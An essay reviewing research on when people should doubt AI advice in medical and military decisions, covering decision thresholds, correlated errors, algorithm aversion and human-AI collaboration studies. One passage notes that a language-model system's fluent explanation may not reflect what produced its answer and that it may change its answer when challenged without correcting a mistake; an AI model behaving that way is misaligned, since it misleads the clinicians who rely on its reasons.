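Sometimes both sides of a disagreement are being cautious. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs. Clots in the lung can be fatal if untreated, though small ones may not need treatment, and blood thinners can cause major bleeding. Each recommendation guards against a different danger, so telling the doctor to be more careful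 because the patient could die doesn't settle which one to doubt.

### Not knowing how reliable the advice is

An AI's record may be weak evidence about the case at hand. Paaßen and colleagues write that people who understand a system's limits can appropriately trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, argues that a system can always produce a probability, but doctors have to judge whether that probability can "reasonably be treated as knowledge for this decision ...".

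But not knowing whether an AI is accurate is different from knowing that it is inaccurate. A doctor who doesn't know whether a system is right 60% or 95% of the time can't tell how much to discount its advice, and may know just as little about their own accuracy on an unusual case. Ignorance is therefore a reason to get more evidence, which supports either a fixed check or scaled scrutiny. It is also a reason to define "risk" as including the chance that the advice is wrong as well as the harm if it is. If the developers tested a system only on adults, its advice about a child's scan deserves more scrutiny than its advice about an adult's, even when a mistake would be equally harmful to either patient.

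People may not be able to sense when AI advice is suspect. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) point out that anyone who could always recognize an AI's errors would have little need for the AI. They suggest that a realistic aim is partly to have an intuition of when to be suspicious, and they looked for signs of this intuition in people's visual attention. Students saw colored shapes with labels that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong labels did not draw more attention to a shape than right labels did, although shapes that were hard to categorize did attract more. Colored shapes are very different from medical scans, and experts may do better. Still, the result is a reason to base scrutiny on things people can observe, such as a new scanner or an unusual patient, rather than on a feeling that something is wrong.

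### Checks that are not independent

A human check adds safety only if the person can catch the AI's errors. Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 tumors, and a radiologist working alone would also miss 10. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist will catch about nine of the 10 tumors the AI missed.

Now suppose the radiologist sees the AI's answer first and accepts half of its all-clears without looking properly. Five of the AI's 10 misses get through, and the radiologist overlooks a tenth of the other five, so between five and six tumors get past both. If all 10 tumors are too faint to see on the scan, the radiologist will miss them all even without seeing the AI's answer. Judging the scan before seeing the AI's answer helps with the first problem, but finding such faint tumors requires different evidence, such as a biopsy or another kind of scan.

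This supports a fixed habit of checking, but the checks have to be rigorous. Glancing at the same image with the AI's mark already on it would satisfy an "always check" rule but add very little. The second reader needs to be skilled as well as independent, because a poor reader who works independently will also overturn correct advice.

Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that if the AI gives its diagnosis first, a doctor could work backward and fit their own diagnosis to it. They suggest either designing the system to react only to the doctor's diagnosis or appealing to doctors' ethical conduct. The design is the better safeguard, since the experiments on anchoring suggest that a conscientious doctor can drift toward the AI's answer without meaning to.

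Medical judgments can also lose their independence across a whole health system. If hundreds of hospitals use the same AI and it misses a rare form of a disease, it will miss it in all of them. Doctors with different training might have caught it in some hospitals and warned the rest. A patient who seeks a second opinion elsewhere may get the same AI's answer again.

Shared errors don't necessarily mean more deaths. If the AI and the doctors it replaces would miss equally many patients, a shared error changes who is harmed rather than how many. If someone finds a shared fault, developers can also fix it everywhere at once. But the harm may fall repeatedly on the same group, and people outside that group may never notice. In Paaßen and colleagues' discussion of racial bias, the technology works for white users, who don't notice what they are trusting, while other users find that it keeps failing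 them. The sensible response is for hospitals or regulators to run regular independent checks, including checks on particular groups of patients, since shared errors give an individual nurse little reason to discount every alert.

### Owing reasons to the people affected

Whoever decides to treat a patient or fire a weapon has to answer for that decision. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. It concludes that AI does none of these things, so a clinician can't transfer accountability to it. Paaßen and colleagues add the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take through their own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. A doctor who follows an AI takes a risk, but the same decision is a danger for the patient, who usually had no say in whether the hospital would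 use the system.

Being responsible for a decision doesn't mean a doctor must doubt the AI's advice, because the doctor also has to answer for rejecting advice that was correct. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example of responsible people deliberately leaving the machine alone. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even elite pilots do, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

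Someone responsible for a decision must be able to give those affected a reason for it, such as "I checked her kidneys before giving the fluid." Saying "I trust all machines a little less than they seem to deserve" would not give a reason that concerns the patient. The argument therefore favors checking, and recording why the person followed or rejected the advice.

It is harder to say whether an AI's track record counts as a reason to follow its advice. Doctors routinely act on blood tests they couldn't explain in detail, because the tests have proved reliable. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that, in English negligence law, better average accuracy cannot by itself create a duty to adopt an AI. That argument protects a doctor who declines to use an AI, but it leaves open what a doctor should do after seeing an AI's advice.

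### Is disagreeing with an AI like disagreeing with a colleague?

Doctors check one another's judgment by seeking second opinions. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) examines whether an AI could provide one. It starts from the philosophical view that people with the same evidence and similar expertise should give each other's opinions equal weight. A doctor should therefore become less confident when an equally qualified colleague disagrees. The two can then compare reasons, and one may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need another test.

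Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI can't take part in such an exchange. It produces a diagnosis without giving reasons that the doctor can challenge, and the doctor's reasons can't change the diagnosis. Tools that show which features influenced the result don't solve this, in their view, because the doctor still has to interpret those features. Yet the doctor can't simply dismiss a system that is usually accurate. The burden of proof falls on the doctor, who must either accept a diagnosis they can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

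Their solution is the "rule of disagreement", which requires a second physician's opinion only if the AI contradicts the doctor. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees and then dies before explaining why. They say the first doctor should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but the diagnosis would still be evidence that a sensible doctor would take seriously.

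Part of Kempt and Nagel's argument is also outdated. Systems built on language models can now answer a doctor's questions and revise a diagnosis in response to an objection, an exchange the two thought impossible. But a fluent explanation may not reflect what actually produced the answer, and a system that changes its answer when challenged isn't necessarily correcting a mistake, so doctors still need some way to tell whether the reasons are good.

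In a reply titled *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justification too. A doctor and an AI may reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. But if every agreement also required another physician, the AI would slow diagnosis, which Jongsma and Sand consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

In the earlier example of 100 scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 62 and were both wrong on six of those. Under the rule of disagreement, a second physician would review the other 38 scans, and nobody would catch the six errors. However, the radiologist was wrong on about 10% of the scans where the two agreed, compared with 63% of those where they disagreed, so Kempt and Nagel are right that disagreement is the better signal for when to use a second physician's time. But agreement doesn't rule out an error, as Jongsma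 and Sand point out, and reviewing a sample of agreements would be a reasonable compromise.

Pozzi and colleagues go further and reject any standard protocol for handling disagreements. Getting a second opinion can take too long for a patient with a clot in the lung, and the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment. They object equally to always deferring to the AI and to rules that let people overrule it but don't specify when they should. They recommend finding out why the doctor and the AI disagree. In their example, the doctor has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, which the AI has not taken into account, while the AI can compare the patient with many similar ones. The doctor might reasonably settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed.

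This is good advice for an experienced doctor with time to think, but it is much less useful to a junior nurse with a few minutes and a supervisor who wants the protocol followed. Clinicians also disagree about how expert they should consider an AI to be. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting skin cancer, some participants compared asking the AI to consulting a more expert colleague, while others compared it to consulting a peer or someone less expert.

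### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues take a broader view of what people should doubt. They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance toward a particular use of AI in its social setting. This stance is partly reasoned and partly emotional, and it can begin as a sense that something isn't right.

Their example is a system that predicts a person's risk of future illness. A health insurer uses it to raise that person's premium or refuse coverage. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, the person has good reason to distrust how the company uses it, because the company profits from overestimating the risk. Improving the system's accuracy would not remove this conflict of interest. Holbrook, by contrast, recommends deliberate skepticism about whether the advice is correct.

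Paaßen and colleagues also argue that to tell healthy distrust from mere suspicion, one has to look at what the distrust relies on. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they argue that nobody can doubt everything at once, so any doubt depends on trusting something else. A doctor who distrusts an AI's diagnosis trusts their own experience with the disease. A computer scientist with no medical training might distrust the same diagnosis after noticing a flaw in the image that could have misled the system.

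This is a serious problem for a uniform discount, which uses nothing specific to the case. People with little experience of the task will also struggle with the other policies, because they have little to check the advice against, and they are often the people who most want help. Even well-founded distrust may have no effect if workplace rules require people to follow the system, as Adam Hart found in Henderson.

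Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that healthy distrust could keep people from using AI that would help them. They reply that past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justify taking time to deliberate. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to act on an alert now, because delay may be the most dangerous choice.

### Can a fixed rule of doubt be right?

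A fixed rule of doubt does not depend on how reliable a particular AI is, so it will usually produce miscalibrated trust. The paramedic who treats every 90% estimate as 75% trusts the AI 15 points too little if it is right 90% of the time when it gives that figure, and 15 points too much if it is right only 60% of the time. The discount is correct only if the AI is right 75% of the time. The catapult launch poses a similar problem for a rule of checking and intervening whenever lives are at stake, because intervening during the launch endangers the pilot.

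The best reply is that people in an emergency can't calibrate their trust anyway. Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit between deciding what to do and deciding how to decide. People often choose a rule, a presumption or a routine in advance so that they have less to work out when a situation arises. A nurse at the bedside doesn't yet know whether the advice is correct, so it is fairer to compare a rule of doubt with what people do when they have no rule than with perfect calibration. The experiments suggest that, without a rule, people lean on the AI most when they are unsure or short of time.

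The reply is right that a crude rule can beat judgment in the moment, but it doesn't follow that the rule should be to doubt the AI. "Always follow the AI on this task" is also a rule, and Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit include delegating a decision in their list of strategies. Choosing between these rules takes evidence about how many people each one would save or harm.

The reply also doesn't justify discounting all AI advice by the same amount, because choosing that amount requires the knowledge of reliability that people supposedly lack. A hospital could measure how reliable each of its systems is, but it could then give those figures to staff, who would not need a blanket discount.

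Checks are more dependable because they can reveal something about the patient however accurate the AI is. They take time, so it makes sense to reserve the slowest ones for the mistakes that would do the most harm. In Henderson, a rule to check for kidney failure before giving a large, fast dose of fluid would have protected the patient whether or not the sepsis alert was correct, and the nurse would not have needed to know how often the alert was right.

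## How much evidence should a life-and-death decision require?

A nurse can look for a dialysis catheter without knowing how often a sepsis alert is right. But a commander who must fire or withdraw, or a doctor who must order a scan or send a patient home, also has to know when the evidence is strong enough. In decision theory, that depends on how the harm of acting on a false claim compares with the harm of failing to act on a true one.

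### The decision threshold

Suppose a commander considers killing a civilian nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, and counts these harms as 9 and 1. The commander faces ten people, each with an 80% chance of being an enemy, so about eight are enemies and two are civilians. Firing at all ten would do 2 × 9 = 18 units of harm, and sparing all ten would do 8 × 1 = 8, so the commander should hold fire. If the chance were 90%, firing would do 1 × 9 = 9 units and sparing them would do 9 × 1 = 9. The two choices are equally harmful at that point, and firing is better only above it. This break-even probability is the decision threshold:

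threshold = harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of failing to act)

For the missile, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. If a doctor thinks a missed cancer is nineteen times as bad as an unneeded scan, acting wrongly is the smaller harm, so the threshold for ordering the scan is 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 0.05. Two life-and-death decisions can therefore require very different levels of confidence, in this case 90% and 5%.

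Pauker and Kassirer introduced this formula to medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the harm of failing to act is the benefit that treatment would have brought to a patient who has the disease. A weaker treatment therefore needs a higher threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg give an example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019) of a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, it does more good than harm only for patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevents one in five, the threshold falls to 5%.

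Doctors' actual thresholds vary just as widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, bases most of its urgent cancer referral recommendations on a 3% risk that cancer is causing the symptoms. Its guideline group wanted a threshold below 5% to improve diagnosis, and settled on 3% after considering the financial costs and clinical drawbacks. That threshold implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unneeded referral, although the group did not start from such a ratio.

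The threshold also determines which advice deserves more doubt. If firing requires a 90% chance that the target is an enemy, advice to fire needs strong support. Advice to hold fire needs very little, because a chance of just over 10% that the target is a civilian is enough to justify it. For the scan, an all-clear needs the stronger support, because the doctor must be at least 95% certain of it before acting on it.

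A uniform discount ignores this difference. Vickers and colleagues consider dividing all of a model's cancer risks by ten. The model would still rank patients in the right order, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and would decline a biopsy. With a milder discount, patients whose risk is just above the threshold for biopsy would also decline one.

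### What a flag is worth

Many systems give a flag instead of a probability. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, can convert a flag into a probability. The calculation requires how common the condition is, what share of real cases the AI flags (its sensitivity) and what share of the other cases it flags by mistake (its false alarm rate).

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It might look for enemies in a place where one person in ten is an enemy, or for tumors among patients of whom one in a hundred has one:

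| | Looking for enemies | Looking for tumors |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 9 |
| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| Probability that a flag is right | 50% | 8% |
| Decision threshold | 90% | 5% |
| Best response to a flag | Hold fire | Order a scan |

The doctor should act on a flag that is wrong eleven times in twelve, but the commander should not act on one that is wrong half the time. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, so no single level of trust in it would lead to both decisions. If half of the 1,000 people in the first column were enemies, the same AI would flag 450 enemies and 50 civilians, and the probability that a flagged person is an enemy would rise to 90%.

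The table also shows a weakness in judging reliance by outcomes. The case-by-case definition counts 99 of the doctor's scans as over-reliance, even though each was the right decision given what the doctor knew. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the same standard in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. This standard can mislead when one mistake is nineteen times worse than the other.

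### When a second opinion adds nothing

The commander could ask for a second check. Suppose it is as accurate as the AI and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. It would flag 81 of the 90 enemies the AI flagged and nine of the 90 civilians. That leaves 90 people with both flags, of whom 81 are enemies. The probability that each is an enemy is therefore 0.9, which just reaches the threshold.

If the second check copies the first, it flags all 180 people again and the probability stays at 0.5. If it copies the first check half the time and judges independently the other half, two flags mean a probability of about 0.63, well short of what the commander needs. In both cases the commander sees two matching flags on the screen, just as with a fully independent check. A commander who mistakes a copy for an independent check will believe the probability is 0.9 and fire, and half of the people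 killed will be civilians.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. In their medical example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag, taken by itself, means a 6.5% chance of disease, while two independent flags mean 83.1%. If the AI mainly summarizes the X-ray the doctor has already read, its flag tells the doctor almost nothing new, though it could still help someone less expert.

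Amin and colleagues then modeled a person who always treats the AI's evidence as separate from their own. When the two share little evidence, the AI still helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse than having no AI, because the person counts the shared evidence twice. With high overlap, letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better. The person in this model knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so even perfectly calibrated trust does not prevent the harm. Real people may notice some of the overlap, which would reduce the harm.

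### When the person and the AI disagree

When a person and an adviser disagree on a choice between two answers, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the person is right 72% of the time, like the laboratory participants in the drone experiments, the adviser is right 50% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the adviser is right in 14 (0.50 × 0.28 × 100) and only the person is right in 36 (0.72 × 0.50 × 100), so the adviser is right in 14 of 50 disagreements, or 28%. If the adviser were 85% accurate, only the adviser would be right in about 24 cases and only the person in about 11, so the adviser would be right in about 69% of disagreements. When both mistakes are equally bad, switching to the adviser's answer makes sense only if the adviser is more accurate than the person.

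By this rule, the drone-strike participants did not reason badly about whom they were looking at. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if they had been right, switching would have been the better choice in most disagreements. They also switched mainly when unsure, which is sensible because an adviser only has to be better than the person on that particular image.

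Their mistake was to believe that the robot was competent. They had some grounds for this, but none showed that it could do the task. In the study by Holbrook and colleagues, the robot said that it was programmed to process this kind of imagery but could make mistakes. It also claimed that its software was separate from the software showing the images, and it agreed with each participant's answer in a practice trial.

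The robot disagreed with participants half the time, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from this that it was faulty, but theiterated disagreement was weak evidence. A robot that was right 85% of the time would disagree with a 72%-accurate person on about four of the 12 trials, compared with the six that participants saw. A robot answering at random would be less than twice as likely as that one to disagree exactly six times. Someone who was guessing would disagree half the time even with a perfect robot, so participants who doubted their own memory had no reason to find the disagreements suspicious.

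The decisions to fire are harder to defend. Suppose a participant remembered seeing civilians, but a robot that really was 85% accurate identified them as enemies. The probability that they were enemies would be about 69%, which is enough to change the identification but far below a 90% threshold for firing. Firing would be justified only if killing civilians was less than about 2.2 times as bad as sparing enemies. Some participants may have thought so, because in the scenario surviving enemies would kill civilians.

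Participants seem to have set a somewhat stricter standard for killing. They resisted being talked into a strike more than being talked out of one, and the estimated gap was larger for the decision to fire than for the identification. It is unclear whether their standard was strict enough, because the experiments did not measure how they weighed the two harms.

### When a check is worth the delay

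A check is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm the delay causes. It can prevent harm only if its result could change the decision. A National Academies text describes an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who would treat the patient at either probability does not need the test to decide on treatment.

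In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer set two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and decide based on the result. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on how much good or harm the treatment can do.

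The commander's problem shows how much the quality of a check matters. Suppose the AI has flagged 200 people, half of them enemies, and killing a civilian again counts as 9 and sparing an enemy as 1:

| Second check | Probability of an enemy after two flags | Least possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (one flag only) | 100 |
| Copy of the first | 50% | 100 |
| Independent, 90% sensitivity, 10% false alarms | 90% | 100 |
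| Independent, 95% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 95% | 50 |

Without a check, the best choice is to spare everyone, which does 100 units of harm because 100 enemies go free. The independent check in the third row raises the probability from 50% to 90% but does not reduce the harm, because firing and holding fire are equally harmful at exactly 90%. With the slightly better check in the last row, the commander kills five civilians (45 units) and spares five enemies (5 units), which halves the harm. The check prevents 50 units of harm across 200 people, so it is worthwhile if the delay does less than a quarter of a unit of harm per person. If the commander mistook the copy for an independent check and fired on everyone it flagged, the harm would be 900 units.

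In Henderson, the check took little time. Suppose that one in 50 patients with a sepsis alert has a condition that makes a large, fast dose of fluid dangerous, and that a quick check always reveals it. Checking every patient is worthwhile if the delay harms each of them no more than a fiftieth as much as the wrong dose would harm the one with the condition. A delay of a few seconds at the bedside would easily meet that standard.

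The idea of scaling scrutiny to risk needs refining, because the gravest decision is not always the one that most needs a check. The evidence may already be overwhelming, the only available check may repeat the AI's mistakes, or waiting may be more dangerous than acting.

### Too much reliance or the wrong cases?

Guo and colleagues extend this reasoning from one decision to a series. They measure reliance loss and discrimination loss as shares of what the person and the AI could gain by working together. To calculate that possible gain, they take the score of an ideal reasoner who knows how likely each side is to be right in every case, and subtract the score of the better simple policy, either always following the person or always following the AI.

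In the earlier example of 100 scans, there were 14 correct answers to gain, and the trusting reader lost only one of them by following the AI too often. A policy that changed only that reader's overall level of doubt could therefore have recovered at most one of the 14.

The framework scores results by their value rather than by a count of errors, so it can treat a missed tumor as much worse than a needless biopsy. It also shows when doubting the AI has little benefit. In the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner gained very little by also considering the human answers. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction lost less from relying on the AI too often or too rarely, but slightly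 more from failing to distinguish the cases where they should follow it from those where they should not. Improving how often people rely on the AI therefore does not necessarily improve their judgment about when to do so.

In a follow-up, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the available information people used. When people with AI help tried to spot deepfake videos, their decisions captured about 30% of that information's value, while the AI's predictions alone captured about 65%. People saw the better predictions but left much of their value unused, and a policy of doubt could easily lead them to use even less.

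The framework assumes that people form their own answer and then choose between it and the AI's, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates well. People can settle on a figure in between, as most participants in the study by Love and colleagues did. The framework also doesn't show whether someone followed the AI in the wrong cases because they misjudged the AI or themselves. The drone-strike participants may have misjudged both.

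### Where the arithmetic fails

These calculations need error rates, which decision-makers often don't have. If the AI that looks for enemies has a false alarm rate of 20% in the field instead of the 10% its developers measured, the probability that a flag is right falls from 50% to 33%. Sometimes a rough idea of the rate is enough. A single flag reaches the 0.9 threshold only if the AI's 90 correct flags come with at most 10 false ones among 900 civilians, a false alarm rate of about 1.1%. A commander with no good evidence that the rate is that low should not fire on the flag alone. The method gives no clear answer when the plausible rates lie on both sides of the break-even point.

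When a person and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is less reassuring, although in a two-way choice the more accurate of the two is still right in most disagreements. A 72%-accurate person and an 85%-accurate AI with unrelated errors will be wrong in about 6% of the cases where they agree. If they are both wrong in 10 of every 100 cases overall, that figure rises to 13%. This overlap can't be calculated from their separate accuracy rates, so someone has to compare both sets of answers with the truth over many cases.

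The formula also requires people to weigh different harms on one scale. To do this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many biopsies a doctor would perform to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who says ten has a threshold of 10% and treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. Patients may weigh the harms differently from their doctors. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the formula, if one patient minds a serious bleed twice as much as another, the probability of a clot must be twice as high before blood thinners are worthwhile for that patient. An AI that recommends the same treatment to both patients will be wrong for one of them if the probability lies between their thresholds.

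The question is much harder when the harms fall on different people. Many people would refuse to say how many enemies should be spared to avoid killing one civilian. Under the 2023 revision of the US military's law of war manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, commanders must presume that people are protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise. This presumption gives commanders a starting point for judgment but does not specify how certain they must be, as a percentage, before attacking.

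Commanders make this trade-off even if they never put a number on it. One who fires at 95% certainty but not at 85% is acting as if a civilian's death were between about 6 and 19 times as bad as sparing an enemy. Someone who believes that no benefit can justify the risk of killing a civilian rejects the trade-off. In the formula, that view can only be represented as a threshold of 1, which no evidence from an AI or a person could exceed.

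## What does doubt cost when the AI is right?

Doubt does harm whenever it leads someone to reject correct AI advice. Psychologists began studying this harm in the 1950s, when the advice came from simple formulas. Their findings are still central to the case against deliberate skepticism, and experiments with modern AI have added to that case.

### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting things such as whether a patient would recover or a parolee would reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the information, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines it the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though many of the formulas were crude. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical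 versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface that Meehl added in 1996, when there were 136 such studies. Experts had done better than the formula in no more than 5% of them, and many of the rest were ties.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, considers what happens when an expert can see the formula's answer and overrule it, which these contests don't show. In one study it describes, clinicians tried to detect progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A formula got 83% of the cases right, while experienced clinicians got 58% and inexperienced ones 63%. When the clinicians could also see the formula's answers, the experienced group rose to 75% and the inexperienced group to 68%, still below the 83% they would have got by copying the formula every time.

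Part of the formula's advantage is consistency. An expert who is tired or has just seen a memorable case may judge the same information differently than on another day. Experts also often don't find out whether their predictions came true, so they have little chance to learn which hunches are reliable.

Meehl allowed for an exception that psychologists still call the broken leg. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted the exception but warned that experts find too many of them. When experts can overrule a formula, they tend to introduce more errors than they correct.

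A real broken-leg exception is easy to verify and almost settles the question by itself. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed in Henderson comes close to that standard, but a feeling that this patient is somehow different does not.

### Losing faith after a mistake

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Seeing the model make mistakes put them off, although the human forecasters made larger ones.

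An August 2026 article in Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This seems to conflict with the drone experiments, in which most people deferred to a robot whose advice was random. One likely reason is that Dietvorst's participants saw the model fail, while the drone participants never found out when the robot was wrong. The same person could easily rely too much on a new system and too little on it after its first obvious mistake.

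Freel, Pias and colleagues tested how much a single false alarm lowers trust in an AI in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025). They asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images with an AI's classifications. Some saw no mistakes, and the others saw one harmless image that the AI had flagged as dangerous. In the military role, people who saw a serious false alarm on the last image rated their trust about 0.85 points lower on a five-point scale than people who saw no mistakes. A mild false alarm in the same position did not detectably lower trust. In the social media role, none of the differences were statistically significant.

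Some loss of trust is reasonable after a serious error. But a false alarm is very weak evidence about the reliability of the AI's all-clears, so it is a poor reason to trust those less too. Freel and colleagues asked for a single trust rating at the end, so their experiment can't show whether people would have discounted all-clears in later decisions.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. Recordings from Aegis, the ship's automated combat system, later showed that its readings had been correct. The plane was climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending toward the ship.

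Aegis supplied the airliner's altitude, speed and transponder signals, but the crew had to decide what they meant. The crew did not overrule a computer that had recognized an airliner, though people sometimes tell the story that way. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and wrongly linked it to the airliner. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led crew members to distort the data without realizing it.

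Routinely discounting what the system reported would not have saved the passengers, because its altitude readings were some of the best evidence against firing. A fixed rule to compare two of those readings before launching a missile might have saved them, since the comparison would have shown that the plane was climbing. The disaster therefore supports adding a well-chosen check rather than discounting everything the system reports. The case is weaker evidence about how people treat AI recommendations, because the crew misread data and never received a recommendation to hold fire.

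### People working with AI

One disaster also can't show how often people lose by overruling a machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

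Much depended on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised performance above either one by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, people working with it fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
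|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 73%. The participants scored four points less. Since a hotel review is either fake or genuine, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, so in every 100 reviews the participants must have rejected right advice about four more times than they rejected wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI. If so, doubt does the most harm to the people who most need help.

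The AI in these experiments is now old, and so is the AI in an influential study of radiologists that first circulated in 2023. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an image classifier published in 2019, or both. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Radiologists who saw its probabilities moved their own estimates toward them, but on average became no more accurate. Seeing the probabilities improved their accuracy when the classifier gave a disease a probability near zero, but reduced it by a similar amount when the probability was intermediate.

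Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, although only 16% of participants said they thought it was inaccurate. They also treated its prediction as separate evidence even though both judgments came from the same X-ray, the double counting that Amin and colleagues modeled. A policy of extra doubt would make the first error worse. More trust would not fully solve the problem either, because in Agarwal and colleagues' model the AI's advice is harmful only when people double count. Someone who only gave the AI too little weight would still benefit from it. They conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

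The gap between the AI alone and the people using it was even wider with language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians using GPT-4 had to decide what to ask it and may never have seen the answer it would have given alone, so this gap does not directly measure rejected advice.

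### Results from newer trials

Physicians in more recent trials have generally benefited more from AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation study from September 2026, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without the AI and 75% with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 76 reported a benefit. Most of the studies measured short-term performance on a task, so they don't show whether patients fared better.

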